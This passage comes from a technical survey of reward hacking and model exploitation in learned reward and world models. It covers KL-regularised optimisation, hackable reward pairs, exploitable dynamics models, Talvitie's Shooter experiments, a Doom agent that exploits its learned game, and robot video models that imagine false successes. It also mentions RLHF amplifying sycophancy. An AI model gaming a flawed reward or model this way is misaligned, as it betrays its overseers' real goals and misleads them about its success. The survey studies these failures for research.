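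Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety either. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall as they optimised language reward models harder, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depended on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are standard normal and the score is exact except for plans with true values between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with standard deviation 2. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to mediocre plans. As the threshold for accepting a plan rises, the expected true value of the accepted plans tends to 1, because plans at the upper edge of the noisy range need a smaller error to pass. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. With either limit, raising the threshold eventually stops improving the accepted plans, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value.

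Some visual reward models, including Robometer, have outputs limited to a range such as 0 to 1. This rules out heavy tails, but failed plans can still tie with successful ones at the maximum score. Suppose one in 1,000 sampled plans opens the drawer, and the reward model gives a score of 1 to every success and to one per cent of the failures. Only about one in 11 of the plans scoring 1 then opens the drawer. Further search cannot improve on that, because no plan can score higher.

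### How training reweights behaviour

Policy training selects less abruptly than a planner that takes the single best plan. A common objective rewards high scores but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Let $x$ be a complete attempt at the task, $\pi_0(x)$ its probability under the initial policy, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

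$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}[\hat r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0).$$

The best solution follows in two steps. First, write the KL divergence as the expected value of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ and move the reward inside the same logarithm:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{\hat r(x)/\beta}}\right].$$

Then define

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{\hat r(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{\hat r(x)/\beta}\big],$$

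so that the objective becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimum is the initial policy with every attempt reweighted by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the initial policy as a prior and the exponential as evidence.

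MPPI weights its sampled plans by the same exponential, with the temperature τ in place of β. The formula is exact only if the policy controls the whole attempt. A robot's policy can change how often the fingers reach for the handle, but it can't reweight the chance that they slip.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula to study language models that agree with users' false beliefs. Their theorem covers any kind of behaviour. If $A$ is a set of attempts and $P$ its probability, then

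$$P_{\pi^*}(A)-P_{\pi_0}(A)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(\mathbf 1_A,\,e^{\hat r/\beta}\big)\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\,P_{\pi_0}(A)\,\big(\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\hat r\mid A]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\hat r]\big).$$

The approximation holds for weak optimisation, when β is large. In this range, a behaviour becomes more frequent exactly when its mean reward exceeds the average reward of the initial policy. So if most attempts fail, a trick with a middling score can become more frequent along with real successes.

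Under strong optimisation, the highest rewards matter more than the mean. Suppose 95 per cent of a robot's attempts score 0.5. In the other 5 per cent the arm hides the drawer, and nine in ten of these attempts score 0.1, but one in ten scores 1. Hiding the drawer has a mean reward of only 0.19, against 0.48 for all attempts, so weak optimisation makes it rarer. The exact formula gives the following shares:

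| β | Attempts in which the arm hides the drawer |
|---|---|
| initial policy | 5% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.6% |
| 0.1 | 44% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

An engineer who checked the policy only at β = 0.5 would conclude that training was removing the problem.

Restarting the penalty has a similar effect to lowering β. If an engineer trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference policy and trains again, the exponentials multiply. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ such rounds have the same optimum as one round with the penalty β/k. In its experiments, the learned reward matched this prediction, but the true reward was clearly higher with restarts than with a smaller β. The formula describes only the optimum of ideal training, so it cannot account for differences that arise during real training.

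The formula takes a different form for random shooting. Picking the best of $N$ samples reweights them by rank, so only the order of their scores matters. Shapira and colleagues show that the frequency of a behaviour then changes by $N$ times its covariance with $U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of samples that score no higher than a given sample. Suppose the highest-scoring 0.5 per cent of sampled plans are all adversarial and the rest are sound. A planner then picks an adversarial plan 5 per cent of the time with 10 candidates and 78 per cent of the time with 300.

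A KL penalty offers little protection against heavy-tailed rewards, for which $Z$ is infinite at every β. Suppose that under the initial policy the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, for every $t$ above 1. A new policy that raises the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 15 to the mean reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, at a divergence of 0.0003. With standard normal rewards, those two divergences allow increases of at most 0.55 and 0.02. Kwa and colleagues prove that under a heavy-tailed reward, some policies have an arbitrarily high mean reward and an arbitrarily small divergence, though they add that training won't necessarily find these policies. If the extreme rewards are errors, such a policy may be no better than the initial one.

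### Hackable pairs of reward functions

These calculations assume something about how the errors are distributed. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask instead whether a learned reward can be safe for every possible course of optimisation. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be a policy's expected returns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

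$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, switching from one policy to the other raises one return and lowers the other.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

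That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and cleans nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, by 0.6 to 0.5, even though the second earns more true reward, by 1.5 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues consider sets of policies that contain an open subset, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. They prove that two reward functions are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Policies with equal return therefore form parallel planes in the space of these frequencies. If the planes of two reward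 functions are tilted against each other, some change in the frequencies raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

Keeping only policies within some fixed distance of the best return doesn't help, because any such set still contains an open subset. The same is true of the set of nearly deterministic policies. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues show that nontrivial unhackable pairs do exist. (Their proof also requires that the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on one line, a condition that a later paper supplied.) But a trained reward model doesn't necessarily belong to such a pair.

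### Why low training error is not enough

Training error, like held-out accuracy, barely reflects mistakes on rare images. Fluri and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is how far the chosen policy's true return falls below the best achievable.

Suppose a reward model scores a share $\eta$ of its training images just above 1, although the states they show have a true reward of 0. It scores all other images correctly, and the highest true reward is 1. Its mean squared error is only about $\eta$, but a policy that maximises the learned score will go to these wrongly scored states and stay there if it can, earning no true reward while it does.

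A bound makes the role of the data explicit. Let $D$ be the distribution of the training images, $p_\pi$ and $p_D$ the frequencies of an image under the policy and in the data, and $e$ the model's error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb E_\pi|e|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_D\big[(p_\pi/p_D)^2\big]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_D[e^2]} .$$

The first factor measures how far the policy has moved from the data, and training the reward model on that data does not control it. The second factor is the training error. If $\eta$ is 0.001 and the policy always visits the misjudged states, the factors are 31.6 and 0.0316, which multiply to the full error of 1. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) similarly separates the error on the training distribution from an amplification factor that depends on the policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy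 Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a learned reward by the true value of the policy it leads to rather than by its prediction error.

If the data cover every state, a small enough mean squared error $\mathbb E_D[e^2]$ guarantees a small error in every state. When each state makes up at least a share $p$ of the data, no single error can exceed $\sqrt{\mathbb E_D[e^2]/p}$. With a million equally common states, the mean squared error would have to be 0.00000001 to ensure that no state is wrong by more than 0.1. There are far more than a million possible camera images, so the same guarantee for all of them would require an even smaller error.

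### When the dynamics model reverses the ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies the same problem in dynamics models. It keeps the reward function fixed and compares two models of how actions change the state. The models are *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the models rank in strictly opposite orders. When one model is the real world and the other is learned, improving a policy in the learned model can make it worse in reality.

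The main theorem has the same form as the one for rewards. On any set of policies that contains an open subset, two dynamics models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The earlier proof does not carry over, because a policy's return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof compares the gradients of the returns under the two models. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small step raises one return and lowers the other. If they point in the same direction throughout the open subset, the two rankings must agree everywhere. This second part relies on a return being a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. The argument also covers rewards, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues is a special case.

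The paper also shows that every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. Suppose the models rank two policies in opposite order. We can then define a new reward as how much more often the worse policy takes each action in each state of the real environment than the better one does. This reward ranks the worse policy higher, so it forms a hackable pair with the original reward. At least for two given policies, an error in predicting what happens can therefore always be restated as an error in the reward.

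An error in the reward function can reverse the ranking of two policies even when no error in the dynamics model could. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing the left button and another rewards pressing the right one. One policy always presses left, and the other always presses right. The two reward functions rank these policies in opposite order. No error in the dynamics model could reverse either ranking, because the returns don't depend on what the buttons do to the state.

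Even when the set of policies is finite, there is no general guarantee that two dynamics models can rank the policies differently and still be unexploitable. The paper constructs a task with three policies for which no such pair of models exists. Every dynamics model ranks these three policies correctly, so a planner choosing among them could not go wrong, although the paper presents the example as bad news.

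### The safe horizon

A reversal matters little if the two policies are almost equally good. The paper therefore calls two models ε-exploitable only if each prefers a different policy by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities the two models give to any set of next states. The models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

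$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The proof starts from a bound $B$ on how much a policy's return can differ between the two models. With $h=1/(1-\gamma)$, it is

$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

If the two models ranked two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$, the margins would add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Their sum is at most $2B$, because each policy's return differs by at most $B$ between the models. So a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ requires $B>\varepsilon$, and solving $B=\varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the formula.

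For a dynamics model with δ = 0.01, the largest possible reversals are:

| γ | Effective horizon | Largest possible return | Largest possible reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 steps | 10 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 20 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 50 |

With a long horizon, a one per cent error per step can reverse a preference worth half the maximum return. In the worst case, one action keeps the agent in a rewarding state, another risks trapping it in a worthless one, and the learned model does not distinguish between the two actions. Other models cause much smaller reversals. In two of the paper's exploitable examples with γ = 0.9, the actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with the theorem's bounds of 8.8 and 8.5. In another example, with δ = 0.14, the ranking was entirely correct.

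The guarantee is of little use for most of the visual world models described so far. If a model predicts a single next latent vector and the correct one differs even slightly, the two predictions have no outcome in common, so δ is 1. The safe horizon is then $1+\varepsilon$, barely more than one step.

### How far the theorems reach

Both impossibility theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, and policies that can see the state. Neither assumption holds for a robot with a camera. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves continuous and partially observed problems to future work. A decision-time planner also compares a finite sample of fixed action sequences rather than searching an open set of random policies, and a sample of a few hundred may contain no reversal. The unhackability result in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses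 an even smaller set, containing only a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward.

The gradient argument requires weaker assumptions than the full theorem. It holds wherever actions are continuous and both returns are smooth, so it also covers a planner that adjusts an action sequence by gradient steps. But its conclusion, that reversals exist, can be weak. If the gradients of the predicted and true returns differ by 10 degrees, one in 18 of all small changes to the plan raises one return and lowers the other. A small step along the predicted gradient still achieves 98 per cent of the true improvement possible with a step of that size. Such steps begin to lower the true return only when the angle exceeds 90 degrees.

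Skalse and colleagues similarly call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts policies with a low learned reward and a high true reward, even though an optimiser is unlikely to find such complicated behaviour. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every pair of policies. Experimenters have to measure how large the reversals are and whether a given search reaches them, because both depend on the reward model, the dynamics model and the amount of optimisation.

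## Scoring predicted frames when the dynamics model is wrong

When an agent plans or trains in imagination, the reward model scores frames predicted by the dynamics model. If the dynamics model is accurate, these frames resemble real ones, so training on real images prepares the reward model to score them. A flawed dynamics model also predicts frames that could never occur, and real recordings can't provide the correct rewards for those.

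### An explosion that the game never draws

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates the problem with a small video game called Shooter. A spaceship at the bottom of the screen moves left and right and fires bullets at three targets near the top. The player loses 1 point for each shot, earns 20 points for hitting the middle of a target, and earns 10 for hitting it elsewhere. Both kinds of hit make the target explode, but the explosions look different.

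The dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next frame from a seven-by-five block of pixels around it in the current frame. For some pixels of a target, the approaching bullet lies outside this block, so the model cannot use it in the prediction. When the bullet hits, the model predicts a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game.

The right reward for an impossible frame depends on the dynamics model that produced it. For this frame, the useful reward is 20, because the same shot would have hit the bullseye in the real game. If a different flawed model produced the same frame after a miss, the useful reward would be 0. A reward model trained on real frames was not trained on this one, so its output depends on how it happens to generalise. A handwritten rule doesn't solve the problem either, because it can be correct for every frame of the real game and still assign any value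 to this one.

### Hallucinated reward error

Talvitie turns this observation into a training target by running the model and the real game side by side. Both start in the same state and receive the same actions. At step $t$ the game is in state $s_t$, while the model has predicted $\hat s_t$. The *hallucinated reward error* compares the reward that the game pays with the reward that the reward model predicts from the model's own frame:

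$$
\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb E\,\big|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat r(\hat s_t,a_t)\big| .
$$

Talvitie's Theorem 5 bounds the average error in the predicted value of an action by this sum. The proof compares the rewards that a fixed sequence of actions produces in the game with those it produces in the model. The difference between the two discounted totals cannot exceed the discounted sum of the step-by-step differences, and averaging over sequences gives the theorem. A planner that relies on these values loses at most $4/(1-\gamma)$ times their average error (40 times when γ is 0.9), plus a term for the planner's own limitations.

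The usual approach treats the two networks separately. It adds the reward model's error on real frames to a penalty for every wrong frame. If rewards lie between 0 and $M$, this gives

$$
\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\Big(\mathbb E\,\big|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat r(s_t,a_t)\big| + M\,\Pr[\hat s_t\neq s_t]\Big).
$$

Talvitie's version of this bound doubles the second term. In both versions, the sum is at least as large as the hallucinated reward error. The two measures count the same reward error when the predicted frame is correct. When the frame is wrong, the usual approach uses the largest possible error $M$, while hallucinated reward error counts only the difference between the reward predicted for that frame and the real reward. For example, a malformed explosion that receives 20 points after a real bullseye adds nothing to the hallucinated reward error.

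### Training the reward model on the model's own frames

Talvitie's algorithm extends an earlier one called Hallucinated DAgger-MC and repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. Choose starting points, half of them from states that the current plan visits and most of the rest from, or just after, states that a good player would visit.
2. From each starting point, run the same random actions in the game and in the model.
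3. Pair each predicted frame with the next real frame to train the dynamics model, and with the real reward to train the reward model.
4. Make a new plan with the updated models.

The second pairing in step 3 is new. Standard training would pair the real reward with the real frame. Half of the starting points come from the current plan, so the training data also include states that the planner reaches.

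Talvitie compared a hand-written reward rule, a reward model trained on real frames and one trained on predicted frames, each with two ways of training the dynamics model. At each decision, the planner simulated 50 random rollouts of 20 steps for each available action and took the action with the highest average return. This search is weak because it compares only a few actions and averages over many rollouts, so choosing actions whose returns were overestimated by chance can explain little of the failures.

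In the first version of Shooter, the dynamics model took seven-by-seven pixel blocks as input, which was enough to predict every pixel perfectly. Planning worked about as well as with a perfect model. Training the dynamics model on its own predicted frames made it slightly less accurate and lowered the score under the hand-written rule, but the reward model trained on predicted frames recovered the lost score.

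In the second version, the bullseyes moved from side to side, and a single frame does not show their direction. A dynamics model trained only on real frames made errors that compounded until its predictions were useless. A planner using this model failed badly with the hand-written rule but beat random play with a reward model trained on predicted frames. Training the dynamics model on its own predicted frames helped much more, and the reward model trained on predicted frames again gave the best results.

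The third version returned to fixed bullseyes and the smaller blocks of seven by five pixels. The hand-written rule failed with both dynamics models because it checks for the exact explosions of the real game, which the models cannot reproduce. It penalizes each shot but consistently fails to detect hits in predicted frames, so not shooting appears to be the best choice. A reward model trained on real frames also did poorly. With the better dynamics model, a reward model trained on predicted frames performed about as well as planning with a perfect model.

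The hand-written rule failed by predicting too little reward, so this is not model exploitation. The failure shows that a reward function that is perfectly accurate on real frames can be useless on predicted ones. MuZero already follows the same principle by training its reward predictions on predicted latent states, while PlaNet trains its reward head only on states corrected by an image.

The theory assumes a deterministic environment. Suppose a chance event gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model reproduces it perfectly. Two separate runs give different rewards half the time, so the hallucinated reward error is 0.5 even though the predicted value is exactly right.

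The theory also assumes that the actions in a rollout don't depend on the state. Random shooting and CEM satisfy this assumption because they use fixed action sequences. A policy trained in imagination violates it because the policy reacts to the frames, so it would act differently in the game and in the model as soon as their frames differ. Even for fixed sequences, the theorem limits only an average error, not the error of the highest-scoring plan. The algorithm also requires resetting the environment to chosen states. In the experiments, Talvitie took some of those states from an optimal player, which would not be available for a new task.

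### Accurate models that lead to bad plans

In the third Shooter experiment, a dynamics model that predicted wrong frames supported good planning. A model that predicts accurately can also support poor planning. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) points out that engineers train a dynamics model to predict the next state but use it to obtain reward, and that accurate prediction does not guarantee high reward. The paper calls this *objective mismatch*.

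In one experiment, researchers started with a dynamics model that gave a return of 176 when used to balance a pole on a cart. An evolutionary algorithm then changed the model's last layer, which contains only about one per cent of the parameters, to lower the return, with a large penalty if the model assigned a lower likelihood to held-out data. The return fell to 98, while the likelihood of the held-out data rose slightly. A CEM planner produced similar action sequences with the original and altered models, except for one peak that a small change in the predictions was enough to alter.

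This was a deliberate attack, so it shows that such models exist but not how often ordinary training produces them. Lambert and colleagues therefore also compared 1,000 ordinarily trained models of the cart and 2,400 of a running body. On data covering the whole state space, likelihood had no clear relation to return. On narrower data, models with higher likelihood tended to get higher returns, with many exceptions. All these models received exact states and a known reward function, so neither images nor a learned reward caused the mismatch.

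As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples near an expert's trajectory. This helped the agent learn the cart task from small datasets, but it requires knowing a good trajectory in advance.

Training the reward model on predicted frames can correct such errors only if the frames retain some sign of the real outcome. Suppose a dynamics model predicts an open drawer after every pull, although the robot's fingers slip off the handle in four pulls out of ten. The predicted frames are identical, so the reward model minimizes squared error by assigning all of them a reward of 0.6, and a planner scores firm and loose grips equally. If a policy trained on this score drifts towards looser grips, the real success rate falls, but the predicted reward stays at 0.6 until someone retrains the reward model on new pairs of predicted frames and real rewards.

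### The Doom agent and its vanishing fireballs

Training in imagination can also push a policy towards such errors. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned version of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained an encoder to compress each frame into a latent state of 64 numbers. A recurrent network learned to predict the next latent state and whether the player dies. The death prediction took the place of a reward model. The policy was a single linear layer with 1,088 parameters, which an evolutionary algorithm adjusted to make the player survive as long as possible in the network's simulation of the game.

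In early experiments, the policy moved in ways that stopped the monsters from firing at all during some episodes. When a fireball began to form, the policy could make it vanish by moving. Neither behavior works in the real game. The policy also received the recurrent network's internal memory as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

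They made the learned game more random so that such tricks would be harder to find. The network predicts a mixture of several possible futures, and a temperature setting controls how randomly the game samples from it. The table shows average survival at different temperatures. The real scores are averages over 100 episodes.

| Temperature during training | Steps survived in learned game | Steps survived in real game |
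|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| random policy | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policy scored almost perfectly in the learned game and slightly worse than random play in the real one. Ha and Schmidhuber explain the result at a temperature of 0.1 by noting that the learned game never switches to a future in which monsters shoot, whatever the player does. Every policy survives, so training cannot favor one over another, and the policy learns nothing about fireballs. On this explanation, the policy did not need to learn an exploit to score well, even though the gap between the two scores looks like extreme exploitation. A random policy's score in the learned game would show how much of the result this explanation accounts for, but Ha and Schmidhuber do not report one.

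The vanishing fireballs are clearer evidence of exploitation, because the policy's own movements caused the error. Ha and Schmidhuber describe these episodes but do not give scores for them. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the policy scored well above the 750 steps that count as solving the task. Finding that temperature required testing policies in the real game.

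### Robot video models that imagine success

Recent robot world models predict video, often with a large pretrained video generator, and they tend to overstate success even when nobody has optimised a policy against them. In *DreamTrue* (2026), world models predicted the results of 240 recorded action sequences from four robot policies. For the baseline models, the line relating imagined success $y$ to true success $x$ was $y = 0.919x + 0.087$. A policy with a true success rate of 10 per cent therefore appeared to succeed about 18 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 90 per cent appeared to succeed about 91 per cent of the time. The models showed successful grasps where the real ones had failed.

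In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip, and kept 484 that failed when executed in the simulated LIBERO tasks. A released world model gave 79 per cent of these failures a value above 0.5. Its values separated failures from successful replays no better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.50. On a longer set of tasks, the same model gave high values to only 2.5 per cent of failures, but it also gave low values to almost all successes.

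Such errors matter for policy training when they favour some actions over others. The robot systems described below train *vision-language-action* policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at a task and makes the actions in the above-average ones more likely. If the world model showed success for every attempt, no attempt would be above average and the policy would not change. But when it falsely shows success for particular failing actions, GRPO reinforces those actions.

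A direct test for exploitation would therefore measure the gap between imagined and real success in the same world model before and after training the policy. An optimistic model has a gap before training, and exploitation should widen it.

### WoVR: false success, critical frames and fresh data

*WMPO* (2025) trains a vision-language-action policy entirely inside a video world model. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do the same in *WoVR*, but design their system around what they call *hallucinated success*. In one example, the predicted video shows the gripper picking up an object, but the same actions fail in the real world.

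The reward comes from a small ResNet classifier trained on frames labelled for success. It estimates the probability that the latest predicted frame shows a finished task, and gives a reward of 1 if this is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Even if the classifier labels every frame correctly, it can reward a grasp that the dynamics model wrongly predicts will succeed. This differs from Shooter, where the predicted frame looked wrong but a high reward was correct.

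Jiang and colleagues also tried a vision-language model that scores progress on an 11-level scale but cannot correct errors in the predicted frames. Policies improved faster at first but ended at about the same success rate, and generating rollouts took three times as long.

WoVR instead tries to make false successes rarer. The video model always receives the first frame of the episode along with recent ones, which keeps the scene from drifting. Some imagined attempts also begin near a moment when the initial policy usually has trouble, instead of at the start. The engineers pick one such moment per task and give the model the first frame and the four real frames leading up to that moment. Starting later leaves less video to predict, so errors are less likely. If each predicted chunk of video has a 3 per cent chance of going wrong, 46 per cent of attempts contain an error after 20 chunks,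 but only 14 per cent do after 5.

The third measure is to update the world model partway through policy training. The world model first trains on 1,500 recordings of the initial policy. After the policy has improved through training in imagination, it acts in the real environment, and 1,000 of its recordings are used in a second round of world-model training. The policy then continues training in the updated model.

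The table gives average success on four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each. For each suite, every method that went beyond imitation used 2,500 recordings from the actual simulator.

| Method | Start from one demonstration per task | Start from all demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 88.1% |
| GRPO in the actual simulator | 44.6% | 89.7% |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 92.4% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% |

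These figures show that training in imagination can make better use of limited data than training in the environment. They do not show how much of WoVR's lead over WMPO comes from less exploitation, because the two systems also use different video generators. On the suite with the longest tasks, WMPO's success rate stayed at 13.8 per cent while WoVR's rose to 35.8 per cent, which is consistent with errors accumulating over long predictions.

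In an ablation on two of the suites, the full system succeeded in 82.5 per cent of trials, compared with 79.7 per cent without the starts near critical moments. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the 1,000 recordings of the improved policy with 1,000 more of the initial policy, success was 77.5 per cent. The amount of data was the same, so the 5-point difference from the full system comes from recording the policy that the world model has to predict. The initial policy succeeded in 50.0 per cent of trials, so most of the improvement did not depend on recording the improved policy.

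The training curves come closest to the direct test for exploitation. Before the refresh, success in the world model could keep rising while success in the actual environment lagged behind, and afterwards the two agreed better. Exploitation would widen this gap, but part of the gap could also arise without any selection for the model's errors, if the changing policy reached situations where an already optimistic model was less accurate.

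### HaWMPO: smaller rewards for suspect video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the world model fixed and reduce the reward for video that seems unreliable. They train a network to estimate a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1 from eight predicted frames, the actions, the current frame and the first frame. The training scores come from comparing predicted with real video of the same actions, using image features, depth and motion, along with a measure of image quality. During policy training, the reward becomes

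$$
\hat r_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha H)\,\hat r .
$$

In the main comparison, α is 0.3, so even the highest score removes only 30 per cent of the reward. The formula also leaves a reward of 0 unchanged, so it cannot correct an imagined attempt that fails but would have succeeded in reality.

The detector separated hallucinated from accurate video chunks with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 on 50 chunks that people had labelled. Image quality alone scored 0.31, worse than chance, so sharp pictures don't indicate correct predictions. The detector's training scores measure how far the whole video departs from reality, so a false grasp that changes only a few pixels could still receive a low score.

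After 200 training steps, the method raised success from 69.2 to 77.2 per cent on one LIBERO suite and from 49.6 to 52.2 on another, but lowered it from 64.0 to 61.6 on a third. With a stronger penalty (α = 1), success on the third suite was 66.2 per cent. On a real humanoid robot, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and WoVR in 29. Only the treatment of suspect video differs in these comparisons, so they show that the penalty can help. Chen and colleagues do not report whether it narrowed the gap between imagined and real success.

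Their version of WoVR leaves out the refreshing step. It reached 49.6 per cent on the suite of object tasks, while the versions without that step in Jiang and colleagues' ablation reached 76 to 77 per cent from nearly the same starting point. This gap between implementations is too large to rank the methods by comparing scores across the two papers.

### World-VLA-Loop: learning from near misses

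*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) traces false successes to missing training data. Robot datasets contain mostly successes, so a video model trained on them has few examples of a gripper closing just beside a cup. Liu and colleagues collected about 50 such near misses and about 50 successes per task. Without the near misses, the share of videos with the correct outcome dropped from 92 to 60 per cent on one simulated task and from 90 to 54 per cent on real-robot video.

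They also attached a reward head to the video generator's internal latents and trained both together on the recorded rewards. This is close to Talvitie's method, because the head learns to predict the real outcome of the recorded actions from the generator's own latents. Removing the head lowered the share of correct outcomes on the first task from 92 to 68 per cent, so the reward loss had also improved the video. HarmonyDream's reward loss similarly improved its dynamics predictions.

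On six LIBERO tasks, training in imagination raised average success from 82.9 to 95.7 per cent. In the real world, the policy placed a cup in 4 of 30 trials before training and 11 after. For pushing a cube into a dustpan, the numbers were 8 and 12. Liu and colleagues then added recordings of the trained policies to the data and repeated the process from the original policy, which raised the results to 15 for the cup and 16 for the cube.

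Liu and colleagues report that the first round of cube training produced reward hacking. The robot tended to move in front of the cube, a trajectory that the first world model did not predict accurately. Because the error was in the predicted motion, this is model exploitation. It occurred even though the number of successful real trials rose from 8 to 12, so better final performance does not rule out exploitation. After the new recordings were added to the training data, the world model handled these trajectories better and the robot's movements became more precise. But Liu and colleagues do not report how often the behaviour occurred, and they did not test the effect of adding the same number of recordings from the original policy. The later gains may therefore come partly from having more data.

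### Replacing only the world model

*DexWAC* (2026) reports a less successful attempt with a robot hand, using 50 recorded trajectories per task to adapt the world model. Training in imagination raised average success only from 65.5 to 67.75 per cent, and the settings of an earlier method made the policy collapse. The paper attributes the difficulty to growing exploitation of prediction and reward errors, and says the problem is worst when the system chooses among several proposed actions by predicted value. It does not measure exploitation separately, so this is only a proposed explanation for the disappointing results.

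*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison between two policies, one trained in an original world model and the other in a version repaired with simulated examples of how different actions change the outcome. Each policy attempted each of four real tasks 50 times, with the same object positions and an operator who did not know which policy was running. The policy trained in the original model succeeded in 46.0 per cent of attempts, and the one trained in the repaired model succeeded in 76.5 per cent. The difference was largest on a two-step task, where the success rates were 14 and 62 per cent.

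Because only the world model changed, its errors must have caused most of the difference. The first policy may have exploited false successes, or it may have learned little because the predicted videos hardly depended on its actions, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's game without fireballs. Distinguishing these explanations would require each policy's imagined success rate before and after training, in addition to the real success rates.

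## Planners that search until the model is fooled

Tian and colleagues measured overoptimisation in decision-time planners by stopping each search at different points and executing the plan it had found so far. They used world models that other research groups had released. In the worst case, the final plan failed on two-thirds of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

### Executing the plan after every iteration

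The main experiments use the world model released with *DINO-WM* on the Wall task, and another latent world model, LeWM, on TwoRoom and Cube. In Wall and TwoRoom, an agent must pass through a door to reach a goal in the next room. In Cube, a simulated robot arm must move a cube to a target position. Both models predict one latent state for every block of five actions, and a plan has five blocks. CEM samples 300 plans in each of 30 iterations, keeps the best 30 each time and returns the mean of its distribution. Tian and colleagues executed the mean after every iteration, always from the same starting state.

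The score here is a distance between image features and uses no trained reward head. The predicted cost compares the predicted end of the plan with a goal image, and the true cost applies the same formula to the frame that the simulator actually reaches. Any gap between the two costs therefore comes from the dynamics model. A trained reward head would add its own errors to the same false predictions. Tian and colleagues expect planners that use learned reward models to behave the same way, but did not test any.

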